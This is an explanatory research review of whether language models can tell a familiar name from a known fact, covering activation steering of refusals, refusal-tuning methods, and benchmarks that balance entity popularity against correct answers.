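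Gemma's refusals also depended on the type of entity. In Brzezinka's larger set, the model refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on occupation, but 3% of the time for cities. The refusals seem to reflect a general caution about biographies more than what the model knows.

Steering shows that familiarity can still control these refusals. Brzezinka took the difference between Gemma-4-12B's average activations for famous and unfamiliar athletes, and added or subtracted it at one layer. Moving the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Moving them the other way lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up biographies instead. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal, and at high strengths they reduced the output to nonsense.

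In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), a probe on the chat version of Gemma 2-2B separated questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer onwards. Yet steering along the average difference between the two sets of activations made the model refuse less often. A sparse-autoencoder feature responded to unrecognised names, but amplifying it by up to fifty times did not change refusals.

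The researchers compared the directions that detect invented entities with one that produces refusals. They built the refusal direction by subtracting the model's output weights for words such as "Yes" from those for words such as "cannot". It was nearly perpendicular to both detection directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to one built in a similar way and −0.06 to one taken from the activations. This angle doesn't predict how a model behaves, since Llama-3.2-1B had a similarly low cosine of 0.20 and refused all the questions about invented entities.

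These results seem to conflict with those of Ferrando and colleagues, who caused refusals in the same model with a recognition feature. The results may differ because the teams intervened in different layers. Ferrando and colleagues' best features were in the middle layers, and the attention heads they identified as extracting facts include one in layer 18 and one in layer 20. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22, after those heads had acted. A direction can therefore detect familiarity very well without affecting whether the model answers.

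Galeone and colleagues partly overcame the problem by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. The model then refused 60% of questions about plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora, up from 13%, and wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. But this test compared the rotated direction with no steering, not with the original direction. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave a refusal rate between 80% and 90%, so the benefit may come from steering in general rather than from the rotation.

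### Evidence of something beyond familiarity

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, that is active on text about uncertain or undisclosed things. Its activation before the model answered distinguished errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73, excluding refusals. However, the test pooled all the entities that the model answered questions about. Errors are more common for unfamiliar entities, so some of the score could come from familiarity. Repeating the test on familiar entities alone would show how much of the score remains.

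Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, offer evidence from a task without named entities. They gave six models 2,406 definitions in English or Chinese and asked for the word each one described. A model failed if it gave no acceptable answer in 21 attempts. The researchers then compared several signals of success or failure:

- how much the model's sampled answers varied;
- the probability the model gave to its own answer being correct;
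- a probe trained on its activations;
- the probability of "Yes" when asked beforehand whether it could pick the word out of four options;
- its stated confidence, from 0 to 100, that it could do so.

The first four separated failures from successes, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.84. Stated confidence was no better than chance. A model's activations and probabilities can therefore contain information about success that its stated confidence does not reflect. This is evidence against the view that internal signals record only how familiar a name is.

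The probe may mostly detect which words are hard for any model, rather than whether this particular model can produce the word. A simple predictor based on four measures of an item's difficulty beat every probe on the Chinese words, and the average failure rate of the other five models beat every probe in both languages. Difficulty may therefore be another proxy, much like fame.

The same experiments show that a model can fail to give an answer it knows. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of "unilateralism", but gave the right word in all 20 further attempts once it had the first letter. Across the English failures, the success rate was 11% on a simple retry and 62% with the first letter supplied. A detector that correctly found the stored word would still have been wrong about whether the model would produce it. Such failures may be less common for facts about people,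 since the same kind of hint helped in only 2% of cases when Xia and colleagues tried it on 300 facts that weren't about vocabulary.

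## Whether fine-tuning on more examples removes the shortcut

A signal in a model's activations helps only if it affects the model's response. Developers usually try to make this happen by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on questions paired with the response they want, either an answer or "I don't know". If the fine-tuned model still relies on fame, the obvious next step is to add more examples. Adding examples from the same mix has a very different effect from adding ones chosen to conflict with the shortcut.

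### Ten times the data with the same 1% of conflicts

Suppose fame predicts the right verdict for 99% of the 10,000 questions in a fine-tuning set. The table compares three ways of enlarging the set. The last column gives the log-odds weight that the ideal predictor assigns to fame.

| Training set | Aligned | Conflicting | Conflicting share | Weight on fame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,900 | 100 | 1% | 4.6 |
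| Ten times as much of the same mix | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 4.6 |
| Original plus 900 conflicting examples | 9,900 | 1,000 | 9% | 2.3 |
| Original plus 9,800 conflicting examples | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 0 |

Training minimises the average loss over all examples. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of conflicting ones from 100 to 1,000, but they are still only 1% of the examples in that average. Adding 900 conflicting examples to the original set also gives 1,000, with a hundredth as much new data, and halves the model's weight on fame.

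The number of conflicting examples can matter as well as their share. If a model is able to learn the true rule, 1,000 conflicting examples could be enough where 100 were not.

### Robustness from a few hundred exceptions

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) provides early evidence that small numbers of conflicting examples matter. In it, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues investigated why BERT and RoBERTa, two families of small language models, resisted shortcuts better than models without pretraining.

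One task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. In the 393,000 training pairs, the second sentence usually follows when the two share most of their words. The test set, HANS, includes pairs that break this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists." A BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, which is no better than guessing. The pretrained models scored between 62.5% and 77.1%.

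The training data contained 727 similar exceptions, less than 0.2% of the total. Tu and colleagues removed pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, starting with the pairs whose sentences shared the most words. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models performed at chance too. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference. So pretraining had helped the models learn from the exceptions, but had not given them the rule in advance.

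A second task shows that the number of exceptions needed depends on how hard the true rule is. The models had to tell whether two questions mean the same thing, and the test pairs used the same words in a different order. The training set contained 247 such exceptions among 364,000 pairs. Pretraining barely helped, and models scored 36% to 43% with it and 41% without it. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, the models soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the reordered questions.

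Determining what a model knows may be closer to the harder task of detecting associated hallucinations, which are false answers that draw on real associations with the entity. Even a probe trained for that task reached an AUROC of only 0.69.

Tu and colleagues also found that pairs that conflict with the shortcut take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on the conflicting pairs kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when accuracy on ordinary pairs levels off will therefore stop too early to get the later gains on the conflicting pairs.

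### Does the training method matter?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses responses marked as good or bad. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared the three methods on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The table gives average accuracy at each percentage for four of their nine patterns.

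| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document: preferred response is "no answer" | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.309 → 0.284 | 0.307 → 0.200 |
| Questions about a document: answer appears late in the passage | 0.439 → 0.320 | 0.305 → 0.301 | 0.302 → 0.290 |
| Questions about a document: preferred response contains a date | 0.399 → 0.423 | 0.311 → 0.302 | 0.304 → 0.317 |
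| Arithmetic: every answer lies between 1 and 5 | 0.538 → 0.643 | 0.787 → 0.779 | 0.800 → 0.751 |

More examples of the misleading pattern often hurt performance, but not always. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved performance on arithmetic, for example. SFT did worst with the "no answer" pattern, which suggests a risk for refusal tuning, because a model that sees mostly refusals may learn to refuse regardless of the question.

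The DPO and KTO models may look steadier than the SFT models because they received less training, rather than because the methods treat shortcuts differently. The SFT runs made three passes through the data instead of one, and their learning rate was four to seven times that of the DPO and KTO runs. Most of the planted patterns also differ from fame. Including a needless date doesn't make an answer wrong, whereas relying on fame leads a model to answer questions it should decline.

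### What a model learns from questions it can't answer

The effect of refusal tuning depends on which questions are answered with "I don't know", not just how many. Kang, Wallace and colleagues showed this with Llama 2 7B (2023) in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They call a question "unfamiliar" when the pretrained model tends to get it wrong, so the term refers to missing knowledge rather than an obscure name.

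Their hypothesis is that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question separately, so it learns one response that does reasonably well on all of them:

P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training questions.

Here sᵢ is the target for question i and L is the training loss. In supervised fine-tuning, P_unf is the overall distribution of target responses to those questions. The model then falls back on this distribution for new questions it can't answer.

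Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions in which the unfamiliar ones always had B or C as the answer. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. For a model trained on unfamiliar questions whose answers were spread evenly across all four letters, the predictions moved towards an even split among all four.

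Three models were then trained on trivia questions. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it guessed when it lacked the knowledge. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it declined more often as test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on as many "I don't know" responses as the second, but on randomly chosen questions. It declined just as often on questions it could answer as on those it couldn't, so more refusals alone would not have taught a model to distinguish the two.

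The second model must have used some signal to detect unfamiliar questions, but the experiment doesn't identify it. The test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the signal could have been largely the fame of the person asked about. An associated hallucination may also never trigger the fallback, because the model has enough material about the person to produce an answer.

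### Refusal tuning on real people

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested refusal tuning separately on the two kinds of hallucination. For each kind, the researchers took 1,000 questions that LLaMA-3-8B had answered with that kind of hallucination and paired them with refusals. They added 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly and kept those answers. After one pass through the data, they tested the model on 200 new questions from each group.

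After training on unassociated hallucinations, which don't draw on anything learned about the person, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused 28% (56 of 200) of the questions that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% (59 of 200) of those it had answered correctly. The model was therefore no more likely to refuse a question it would get wrong through a false association than one it would get right.

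Training directly on associated hallucinations did little better. The model refused 33% of new questions that had produced associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated ones.

A simplified calculation shows how overlapping activations produce this pattern. Suppose a model refuses when a score s = w·h is high enough, where h is the model's activations at the end of the question and w is a set of weights. A training step on a question it should refuse, with activations h₁, adds a multiple of h₁ to w. This changes the score of any other question, with activations h₂, by

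Δs = η (h₁·h₂),

where η is the step size. A step on a question it should answer subtracts a similar amount. What the model learns from one question therefore transfers to others in proportion to how similar their activations are.

Unassociated hallucinations have similar activations, so each refusal example in training raises the refusal score of new ones. Associated hallucinations vary more, so less transfers between them, and their activations overlap with those of correct answers. The silhouette coefficient measures how well two groups separate, with 1 for perfect separation and 0 for overlapping groups. It is 0.40 between unassociated hallucinations and correct answers, but only 0.002 between associated hallucinations and correct answers. When a new hallucination is associated, the refusal examples raise its refusal score, but the correct answers lower it by nearly as much.

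Real fine-tuning can also change the activations, so the overlap makes training harder but doesn't prove that it must fail. Adding more associated hallucinations to the training set might help, because the probe's score of 0.69 shows that some usable difference exists.

The first model would still look successful by its overall score. If its refusal rates held across all 12,293 questions, it would refuse about 73% of those it would otherwise get wrong. But associated hallucinations would rise from 16% of all errors to 43% of the remaining errors. The training would mostly remove errors about obscure people and leave errors about famous ones, and a rule of refusing questions about obscure people would do the same. It would help to check whether the correct answers the model now refuses to give are mostly about obscure people, which would show how far it has learned such a rule.

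### Weighting examples by what the model knows

Several newer methods try to improve on *R-Tuning*, a standard form of refusal tuning from 2024 that sorts training questions by whether the model answers them correctly and teaches it to express uncertainty on the rest. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the two-way split with a score. It asks the model each question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and takes the share of correct answers. A question with score k then receives the training weight

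w = (5k + 1)/6.

A question the model always gets right counts six times as much as one it never gets right. For questions with a score of zero, the target is the true answer followed by a special "I don't know" token, so the trained model gives an answer and then marks it as unreliable.

The study trained Llama 3.2-3B on general, medical and science questions and tested it on two other sets, RefuNQ and SelfAware. The new method attached the token to far fewer correct answers than R-Tuning did. The study doesn't list the share of wrong answers that received the token, but the values below follow from its other figures if R-Tuning was about as accurate as the new method.

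| Test set | Method | Correct answers with "I don't know" | Wrong answers with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefuNQ | R-Tuning | 73.3% | about 89% |
| RefuNQ | Knowledge-weighted | 19.7% | about 55% |
| SelfAware | R-Tuning | 70.7% | about 93% |
| SelfAware | Knowledge-weighted | 17.1% | about 54% |

Much of the improvement on correct answers therefore comes from the model using the token less often on both right and wrong answers. The weighting makes this more likely, because 48% of the questions in the general-knowledge training set have a score of zero but carry only about 19% of the total weight. The new method still separates right from wrong answers better than R-Tuning, though by less than one would infer from the fall from 73.3% to 19.7%.

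The scores can help break the confound because they apply to individual questions. A question about Maradona's teacher would get a score of zero however famous Maradona is. But the training set contains such questions only in their natural proportion, so fame remains a good predictor of the token.

### Removing the unclear cases

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) introduce GeoDe. They train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether it will answer a question correctly, then fine-tune the model only on the quarter of questions about which the probe is most certain, to leave out lucky guesses and other misleading labels. They also use the probe's prediction to decide whether to train the model to answer or decline each question.

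The models were trained on trivia questions and tested on three other sets, using a score from 0 to 100 that combines success at answering and at abstaining. Compared with R-Tuning, GeoDe raised the score of Llama3-8B from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions, from 63.5 to 68.3 on SciQ and from 25.4 to 30.7 on SimpleQA. The gains for Qwen3-8B were smaller, at 2.9, 0.5 and 0.7 points.

These gains are real, but the method could strengthen a shortcut based on fame. In the earlier example with two signals, the detector's predictions are far more certain when fame and the knowledge signal agree, so keeping the most certain quarter would leave only questions where the two agree. Because the labels come from the same probe, fame would then match the label on every training example.

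Whether this happens in practice depends on how much the real probe relies on fame. The tests by An and colleagues can't measure that reliance, because fame and knowledge are also correlated in ordinary question sets outside the training domain. A method that has learned the fame shortcut can therefore still transfer well to new domains.

### Randomising the names

*SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on a few new facts could stop models from ever admitting ignorance on a set of unanswerable questions, although the original models had usually admitted it.

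Their remedy has two parts. They freeze a random 80% of the model's parameters, and they make a copy of each training example with an invented name in place of the real subject. On these copies, training penalises the model for departing from the original model's behaviour:

L = L_facts + γ × KL(p_original ‖ p_tuned).

L_facts is the usual loss on the new facts, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The model learns a fact about one person without learning to answer every similarly worded question about other people.

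Human judges found that models trained with both freezing and the invented names declined appropriately on 95% to 100% of the unanswerable questions. In one setting, the figure was 95% with both, 81% with freezing alone and 63% with the invented names alone. The models also declined 91% to 96% of the time on a set of invented facts they had not trained on. They still recalled 99% of ordinary facts, so they had not started refusing everything.

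But the test questions are mostly about made-up subjects, so a model could pass by declining whenever it doesn't recognise a name. The penalty may even encourage this, because the real and invented versions of a training example differ only in the name. One of the examples does involve a real person. The model was asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025, a date after its training data ended (the answer is Pope Francis). It replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement, while six models tuned in other ways invented an answer. But it also asked who Farrell was, so the name was probably not very familiar either.

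A harder test would use questions about people the model has just learned about. If the new facts include someone's employer but not their birthplace, a question about the birthplace combines a familiar name with a missing fact. Shen and colleagues keep invented names from inheriting the new facts, but this test would show whether the model also declines to answer when it has learned the name but not the requested fact.

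### Counterfactual pairs

Another remedy is to add examples that conflict with the shortcut until it stops working. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) tried this on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence containing "nobody is" always contradicts the first, so a model given only the second sentence could reach 61.6% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels.

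Román Jaimes kept the second sentence and had a language model rewrite the first so that the correct label changed. As a result, each misleading phrase appeared equally often with two different labels. The fine-tuning set contained 14,631 original pairs, a rewritten version of each, and 29,262 ordinary pairs resampled for each pass through the data.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Both versions of a pair correct |
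|---|---|---|
| Before | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Counterfactual pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Counterfactual and ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

The ordinary pairs prevented most of the loss on the original task without reducing the gain on the new one. But the test pairs came from the same rewriting process as the training pairs and targeted the same kind of phrase, so the 81.0% doesn't show how well the improvement would carry over to other shortcuts or to differently written tests. The model was also a small classifier, not a chatbot.

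The same idea could work for fame. A developer could pair each famous name with one question the model can answer and one it can't, such as where Maradona was born and who taught him in primary school. The name alone would then carry no information about whether to answer. Obscure names are harder to pair this way, because the model can answer few questions about them.

### Why balancing can't remove every correlation

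Balancing one feature can unbalance another. If all the answerable questions ask for birthplaces and all the unanswerable ones ask about teachers, a model can ignore the name and decide whether to answer from the type of question. Something like this may explain why refusals hardly spread from one attribute to another in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Román Jaimes met a milder version of the problem when rewriting the sentences reduced one of the three labels from a third of the test set to a sixth. Always giving the most common label would then score about 42%.

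The developer could also balance question type, then wording, then name length. With 20 features that each take two values, there are just over a million combinations. Each would need both questions the model can answer and questions it can't, but most would have no questions at all.

A developer can't balance away every correlation between the text of a question and the right response, and so has to decide which correlations count as spurious. For a given model and a fixed way of asking, the text of a question largely determines whether the model will answer it correctly. If no feature or combination of features in the text predicted the right response, a model would have nothing left to learn from. "Maradona" and "birthplace" may each be uninformative alone, but their combination still has to predict the right response.

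Balancing fame is still useful despite this objection, but success on a balanced set shows only that the model doesn't depend on fame. It may still use other shortcuts. If balancing makes the model stop using fame, the model will also usually do worse on ordinary questions, where fame is real evidence.

### When one example is enough

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, November 2026) showed that a single example can change when a model abstains. The example is an arithmetic problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. It states the rate after the sixteenth minute but not before, so it has no answer. Reasoning models often identify such a gap while working through a problem, but then assume a value and answer anyway.

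The method uses a frozen copy of the model with an added instruction to abstain if the question is unanswerable. In each training step, the model writes 32 responses to the payphone problem without that instruction. The copy then reads the same responses, and training moves the model's probabilities for each next token towards the copy's. After ten steps, Li and Gu tested the model on 744 other questions in mathematics, history and science. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

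| Training | All questions | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| None, but with the instruction at test time | 81.9% | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| 1,120 mixed examples | 82.8% | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| 672 unanswerable examples | 86.0% | 89.1% | 83.4% |
| One unanswerable example | 86.6% | 87.1% | 86.1% |

The single example did better than the mixed set, and about as well as 672 unanswerable ones. Li and Gu attribute this to "gradient dilution", in which answerable examples take up space in training but change little because the model and its copy already agree on them. The result is consistent with adding conflicting examples having a different effect from simply adding more examples. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the now answerable version, accuracy was 66.1%, no better than without training.

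The answerable examples may still have helped. The model trained on one example wrongly abstained on 3.2% of answerable questions, compared with 0.9% after mixed training. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, also scored higher with the mixed set, at 75.4% compared with 73.1%.

One example was enough because the model could already detect when a problem was unanswerable. A probe on the untrained model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable problems with an AUROC of 0.957, and the same probe scored 0.955 after training. Training changed how the model responded when its reasoning had identified a gap in an unanswerable question. The share of these questions it answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%.

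The payphone problem is missing a premise, a number that anyone would need to solve it, and a careful reader can see this from the text alone. The question about Maradona's teacher is complete and has an answer, but a model may lack the knowledge to give it, so the right response may be for one model to answer and another to decline. Fame has no bearing on the payphone problem, so a model can learn to abstain there without learning to distinguish a familiar name from a known fact.

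The method also needs a copy that already abstains in the right places when instructed to. If the copy names a teacher for Maradona as confidently as the model does, the two already agree, and training on that question would change almost nothing. Li and Gu note that the method won't work for factual errors that neither the activations nor the instructed copy can reveal, and suggest using a stronger model or checking answers against retrieved documents instead. Longer training on the payphone problem also made models abstain too often on difficult science questions.

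## Tests that balance fame against the right answer

Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced test, in which choosing by fame gives the wrong answer as often as the right one. They asked models questions that compare two entities, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. These questions have clear answers, and researchers can check separately whether a model can state each river's length correctly. Few web pages compare any given pair, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

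### Comparing entities by size

The ten attributes came from Wikidata: building height, mountain elevation, river length, city population, country population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, people's social media follower counts, chilli pepper heat and atomic number. Most had about 1,000 entities, but there were only 196 countries, 118 elements and 45 peppers. Lehmann and colleagues started from the most popular entities of each type, so the test provides little evidence about truly obscure names.

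They paired each entity with one partner from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half, which gave a mix of near-ties and easy comparisons. Each pair appeared in twelve prompts, half asking for the larger entity and half for the smaller. They used each wording with the two entities in both orders.

The researchers also asked each of ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, for the figures themselves. They used three wordings and kept the reply the model was most confident in. They could then compare three scores:

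- **Pairwise accuracy** is how often the model chooses the right entity.
- **Numerical accuracy** is how often the model's two figures put the pair in the right order.
- **Internal consistency** is how often the model's choice agrees with its own figures.

Ranking pairs by a model's own numerical estimates was consistently much more accurate than asking the model to choose directly. The smallest models chose barely better than chance and would have done better by following their own estimates. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave estimates that ranked pairs more accurately than those of much larger models, but they made worse choices. The gap may be slightly overstated, because when a reply contained several numbers, the scoring kept the one closest to the truth. Even so, many of the errors occurred because models didn't use knowledge they had.

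### Balancing sixteen combinations

Something other than the figures must have influenced these choices, and fame was one candidate. The more popular entity was also the larger one in 68% of country pairs, 65% of stadium pairs and 50% of building pairs. This was true of only 24% of chemical element pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the familiar ones. The average across the ten attributes is about 57%, so fame is a much weaker clue here than in the invented set of a thousand questions.

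Lehmann and colleagues described every comparison by four yes-or-no features:

- **Popularity:** the larger entity is the more popular one.
- **Order:** the prompt names the larger entity first.
- **Co-occurrence:** the larger entity's name is more closely associated with words such as "longest" than with words such as "shortest". They measured this with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect which words appear in similar contexts.
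- **Internal knowledge:** the model's own figures rank the pair correctly.

Four such features have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. For each wording of the question, the researchers counted the examples of the rarest combination and drew that many from each of the others. In the resulting *balanced-orthogonal subset*, each feature is true half the time and is independent of the others. If the features were correlated, an effect of co-occurrence could look like an effect of fame. Mount Everest, for instance, is both the most famous mountain and the one most often called the tallest.

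According to the published counts, balancing discarded 62% of the usable answers from Llama3-1B and 84% of those from Mistral-24B, probably because cases in which a model's own figures are wrong become scarcer as its knowledge improves. Balancing was also incomplete for 15 of the 100 combinations of model and attribute. In those, the number of examples kept is not a multiple of 16, so the cells can't have been equal. All 15 are small subsets of 60 to 90 examples, mostly about peppers and countries.

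### How much each cue matters

The effect of a feature F is given as a *risk ratio*, a measure borrowed from epidemiology:

RR = P(correct | F is true) / P(correct | F is false).

A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. If a model is right on 60% of the balanced subset and the ratio for popularity is 1.2, the model is right about 65% of the time when the larger entity is more famous and about 55% of the time when the larger entity is less famous.

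| Feature | Risk ratio | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B | Strongest surface cue at every size |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 | Present at every size |
| Co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 | Present at every size |
| Internal knowledge | Up to about 1.5 | Grows with size |

In most of the small and medium-sized models, the order of the two names mattered more than whether the model's own figures were right. A test's format can have even larger effects. *ABCD*, a 2026 conference paper, gave thirteen open models multiple-choice questions made entirely of random words, with one option arbitrarily marked as correct. Guessing would score 25%, but several models scored above 95% by picking up patterns in the format.

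Fame had a smaller but persistent effect, which seems to reflect an assumption that famous things are bigger and not just a preference for familiar names. If the more famous of two rivers is longer, a model that always chose the familiar name would be right when asked which is longer and wrong when asked which is shorter. Half the prompts ask for the smaller entity, so the right and wrong answers would largely cancel out.

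The subset balances only what the researchers measured, and not, for example, the difference between the two values. If that difference tends to be wider when the larger entity is also the more famous, those comparisons will tend to be easier, and the ratio for popularity will be too high. Balancing by page views may also leave some effect of exposure, because Mozafari and colleagues found that models' judgments of popularity follow training exposure more closely than page views.

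To estimate how strong a hidden factor would have to be, Lehmann and colleagues used the *E-value*:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the cue and the model's success to fully explain the risk ratio between them. The reported E-values for popularity and co-occurrence are about 1.1 to 1.6, so a fairly modest hidden factor would be enough. These E-values correspond to risk ratios of only 1.01 to 1.16, somewhat below the range reported for popularity. The E-value for order in Qwen3-1.7B is 3.28.

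Risk ratios are hard to compare between models. A gain of ten percentage points gives a ratio of 1.2 for a model that starts at 50%, but 1.125 for one that starts at 80%. The ratio for internal knowledge is easier to interpret because it can be compared with that of a model that always followed its own figures. Such a model would be right exactly when its figures were, so its ratio would be infinite. Even the largest models reach only 1.5, although some of the shortfall comes from noise in the extracted figures.

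### When larger models use their own figures

A simple formula predicted many of the models' choices without using the true values. It used only popularity, co-occurrence and the model's general preference for the first or second position. Its average accuracy ranged from 59% to 70%, depending on the model. For the smallest models, it predicted choices better than the models' own figures did.

Larger models relied on their figures more selectively. Lehmann and colleagues separated the choices that only the figures could explain from those that only the surface cues could explain. In the largest models, the gap between the two figures was about 0.79 standard deviations larger in the first group than in the second, compared with only 0.04 in models with one billion parameters. When the gap is large, both figures can be somewhat wrong and still point to the right answer, so it makes sense to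 trust them. Part of the larger models' advantage therefore came from when they relied on their figures. The analysis is descriptive and doesn't establish what caused the models to switch.

Writing out reasoning before answering, known as *chain of thought*, also helped, raising pairwise accuracy in three Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points and internal consistency by nearly as much. In the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, the effects of fame, order and co-occurrence became negligible. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, fame and co-occurrence mattered about as much as before, and order remained decisive.

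Consistency still fell well short of 100%. In many of the transcripts the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer and then produce figures to justify it. In others, it recalled different figures from those it had given earlier. When asked directly, for example, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. While reasoning about which was lower, it recalled 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis, which is 979 metres high. This counts as inconsistent under the score, even though the model had reasoned from figures.

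### Changing only the wrong answers

PopMCQ, the multiple-choice benchmark by Abdallah and colleagues, tests the simpler preference for a familiar name. It keeps the question and the right answer fixed and varies how famous the three wrong options are. Its 12,210 questions come from four existing sets, including EntityQuestions, the largest, and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. For each question, GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers, and the researchers used Wikipedia page views to select options for six conditions. The table gives average accuracy across 22 open models and the four question sets, along with one model's accuracy on MuSiQue.

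| Condition | Wrong options | 22 open models | Llama-3-8B, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three chosen at random | 42.5% | 44.9% |
| Popular trap | The three most famous, all more famous than the right answer | 43.8% | 45.5% |
| Gradient | Three of decreasing fame, all more famous than the right answer | 42.4% | 43.1% |
| Direct contest | The most famous and two of medium fame | 40.1% | 40.3% |
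| Reverse | Three less famous than the right answer | 43.3% | 44.9% |
| None of the above | The most famous and two obscure ones; "None of the above" is right | 14.5% | 23.2% |

On average, accuracy rose slightly in the popular trap, whereas it should have fallen if models were strongly drawn to famous names. The increase was largest on EntityQuestions, which supplies nearly four fifths of the questions. Mean accuracy there rose from 44.9% in the baseline to 51.0% in the trap, and Phi-2's rose from 45.5% to 67.9%.

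Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous options may be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. They may be right, although GPT-4o rated the more famous options as slightly more plausible, with correlations of about 0.2. Either way, changing the fame of the options also changed how well they fitted the question, so accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of fame.

The commercial models scored lower in the trap condition than in the baseline. On MuSiQue, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4% and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. The 22 open models averaged 35.3% in the baseline and 36.9% in the trap condition on the same questions. Perhaps the stronger models had less trouble with the rest of the task, which made the effect of a famous name easier to see. More plausible wrong options could also explain the drop.

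### Results that follow from the design

The paper concludes that models systematically favour popular options, but bases this mainly on other measures, such as the rank correlation between choosing correctly and the fame of the chosen option. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite in the trap, this correlation is −0.89. However, the correct option in the trap is always the least famous, so any model that makes a fair number of errors will have a strong negative correlation. Falcon-7B scored 26.1% on MuSiQue in this condition, about chance, and its correlation was −0.87. Llama-3-8B had the same correlation with 45.5% accuracy.

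The same problem affects the finding that 99.8% of errors favoured a more popular option. Abdallah and colleagues calculated this figure for questions that five models had answered correctly without any options, to exclude errors from missing knowledge. But none of the trap's wrong options is less popular than the right answer, so the figure should be 100% whatever caused the errors. The shortfall presumably comes from ties or faulty popularity scores.

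Accuracy in the trap on these known questions was only about 52%, which seems more informative. This would be good evidence of attraction to fame if baseline accuracy on the same questions were much higher, but the paper compares it only with the free answers. For Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was 33.5% on the questions it had just answered correctly and 33.6% on all questions. The model was apparently no more accurate on questions it had already answered correctly, which suggests difficulty with the multiple-choice format more than attraction to fame.

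The paper also reports that when models chose a highly popular option in the trap, their average confidence was 0.52 but they were right less than 4% of the time. The models were overconfident, but this doesn't show that fame was the cause, because the design makes highly popular options almost always wrong.

#### The share of choices among the most famous options

A better measure would be how often a model chooses one of the two most famous options. In the trap, both are always wrong. If errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, two thirds of them would fall on these two. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was wrong 68.9% of the time, so the expected rate is

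0.689 × 2/3 = 0.46.

The reported rate is 66%, which would mean that the model chose one of the two most famous options in about 96% of its errors. On its own, this looks like strong evidence of a bias toward famous options.

However, the share is almost the same for very different models. It is about 95% for Llama-3-8B, 94% for Phi-4 and 96% for Falcon-7B, which was close to guessing. Tied popularity scores could produce this pattern. If all three wrong options have the maximum score, a ranking that gives tied options the same position would count all three in the top two. Reporting how often each wrong option was chosen, with ties removed, would show whether ties explain the pattern.

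The commercial models' figures have a more basic problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reportedly chose the right answer 58.7% of the time in the trap and one of the two most famous options 50.5% of the time. These choices are mutually exclusive, yet their rates add up to 109%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates add up to 107.5%. The tests must differ somehow from the published description, so the drops in accuracy are also less certain.

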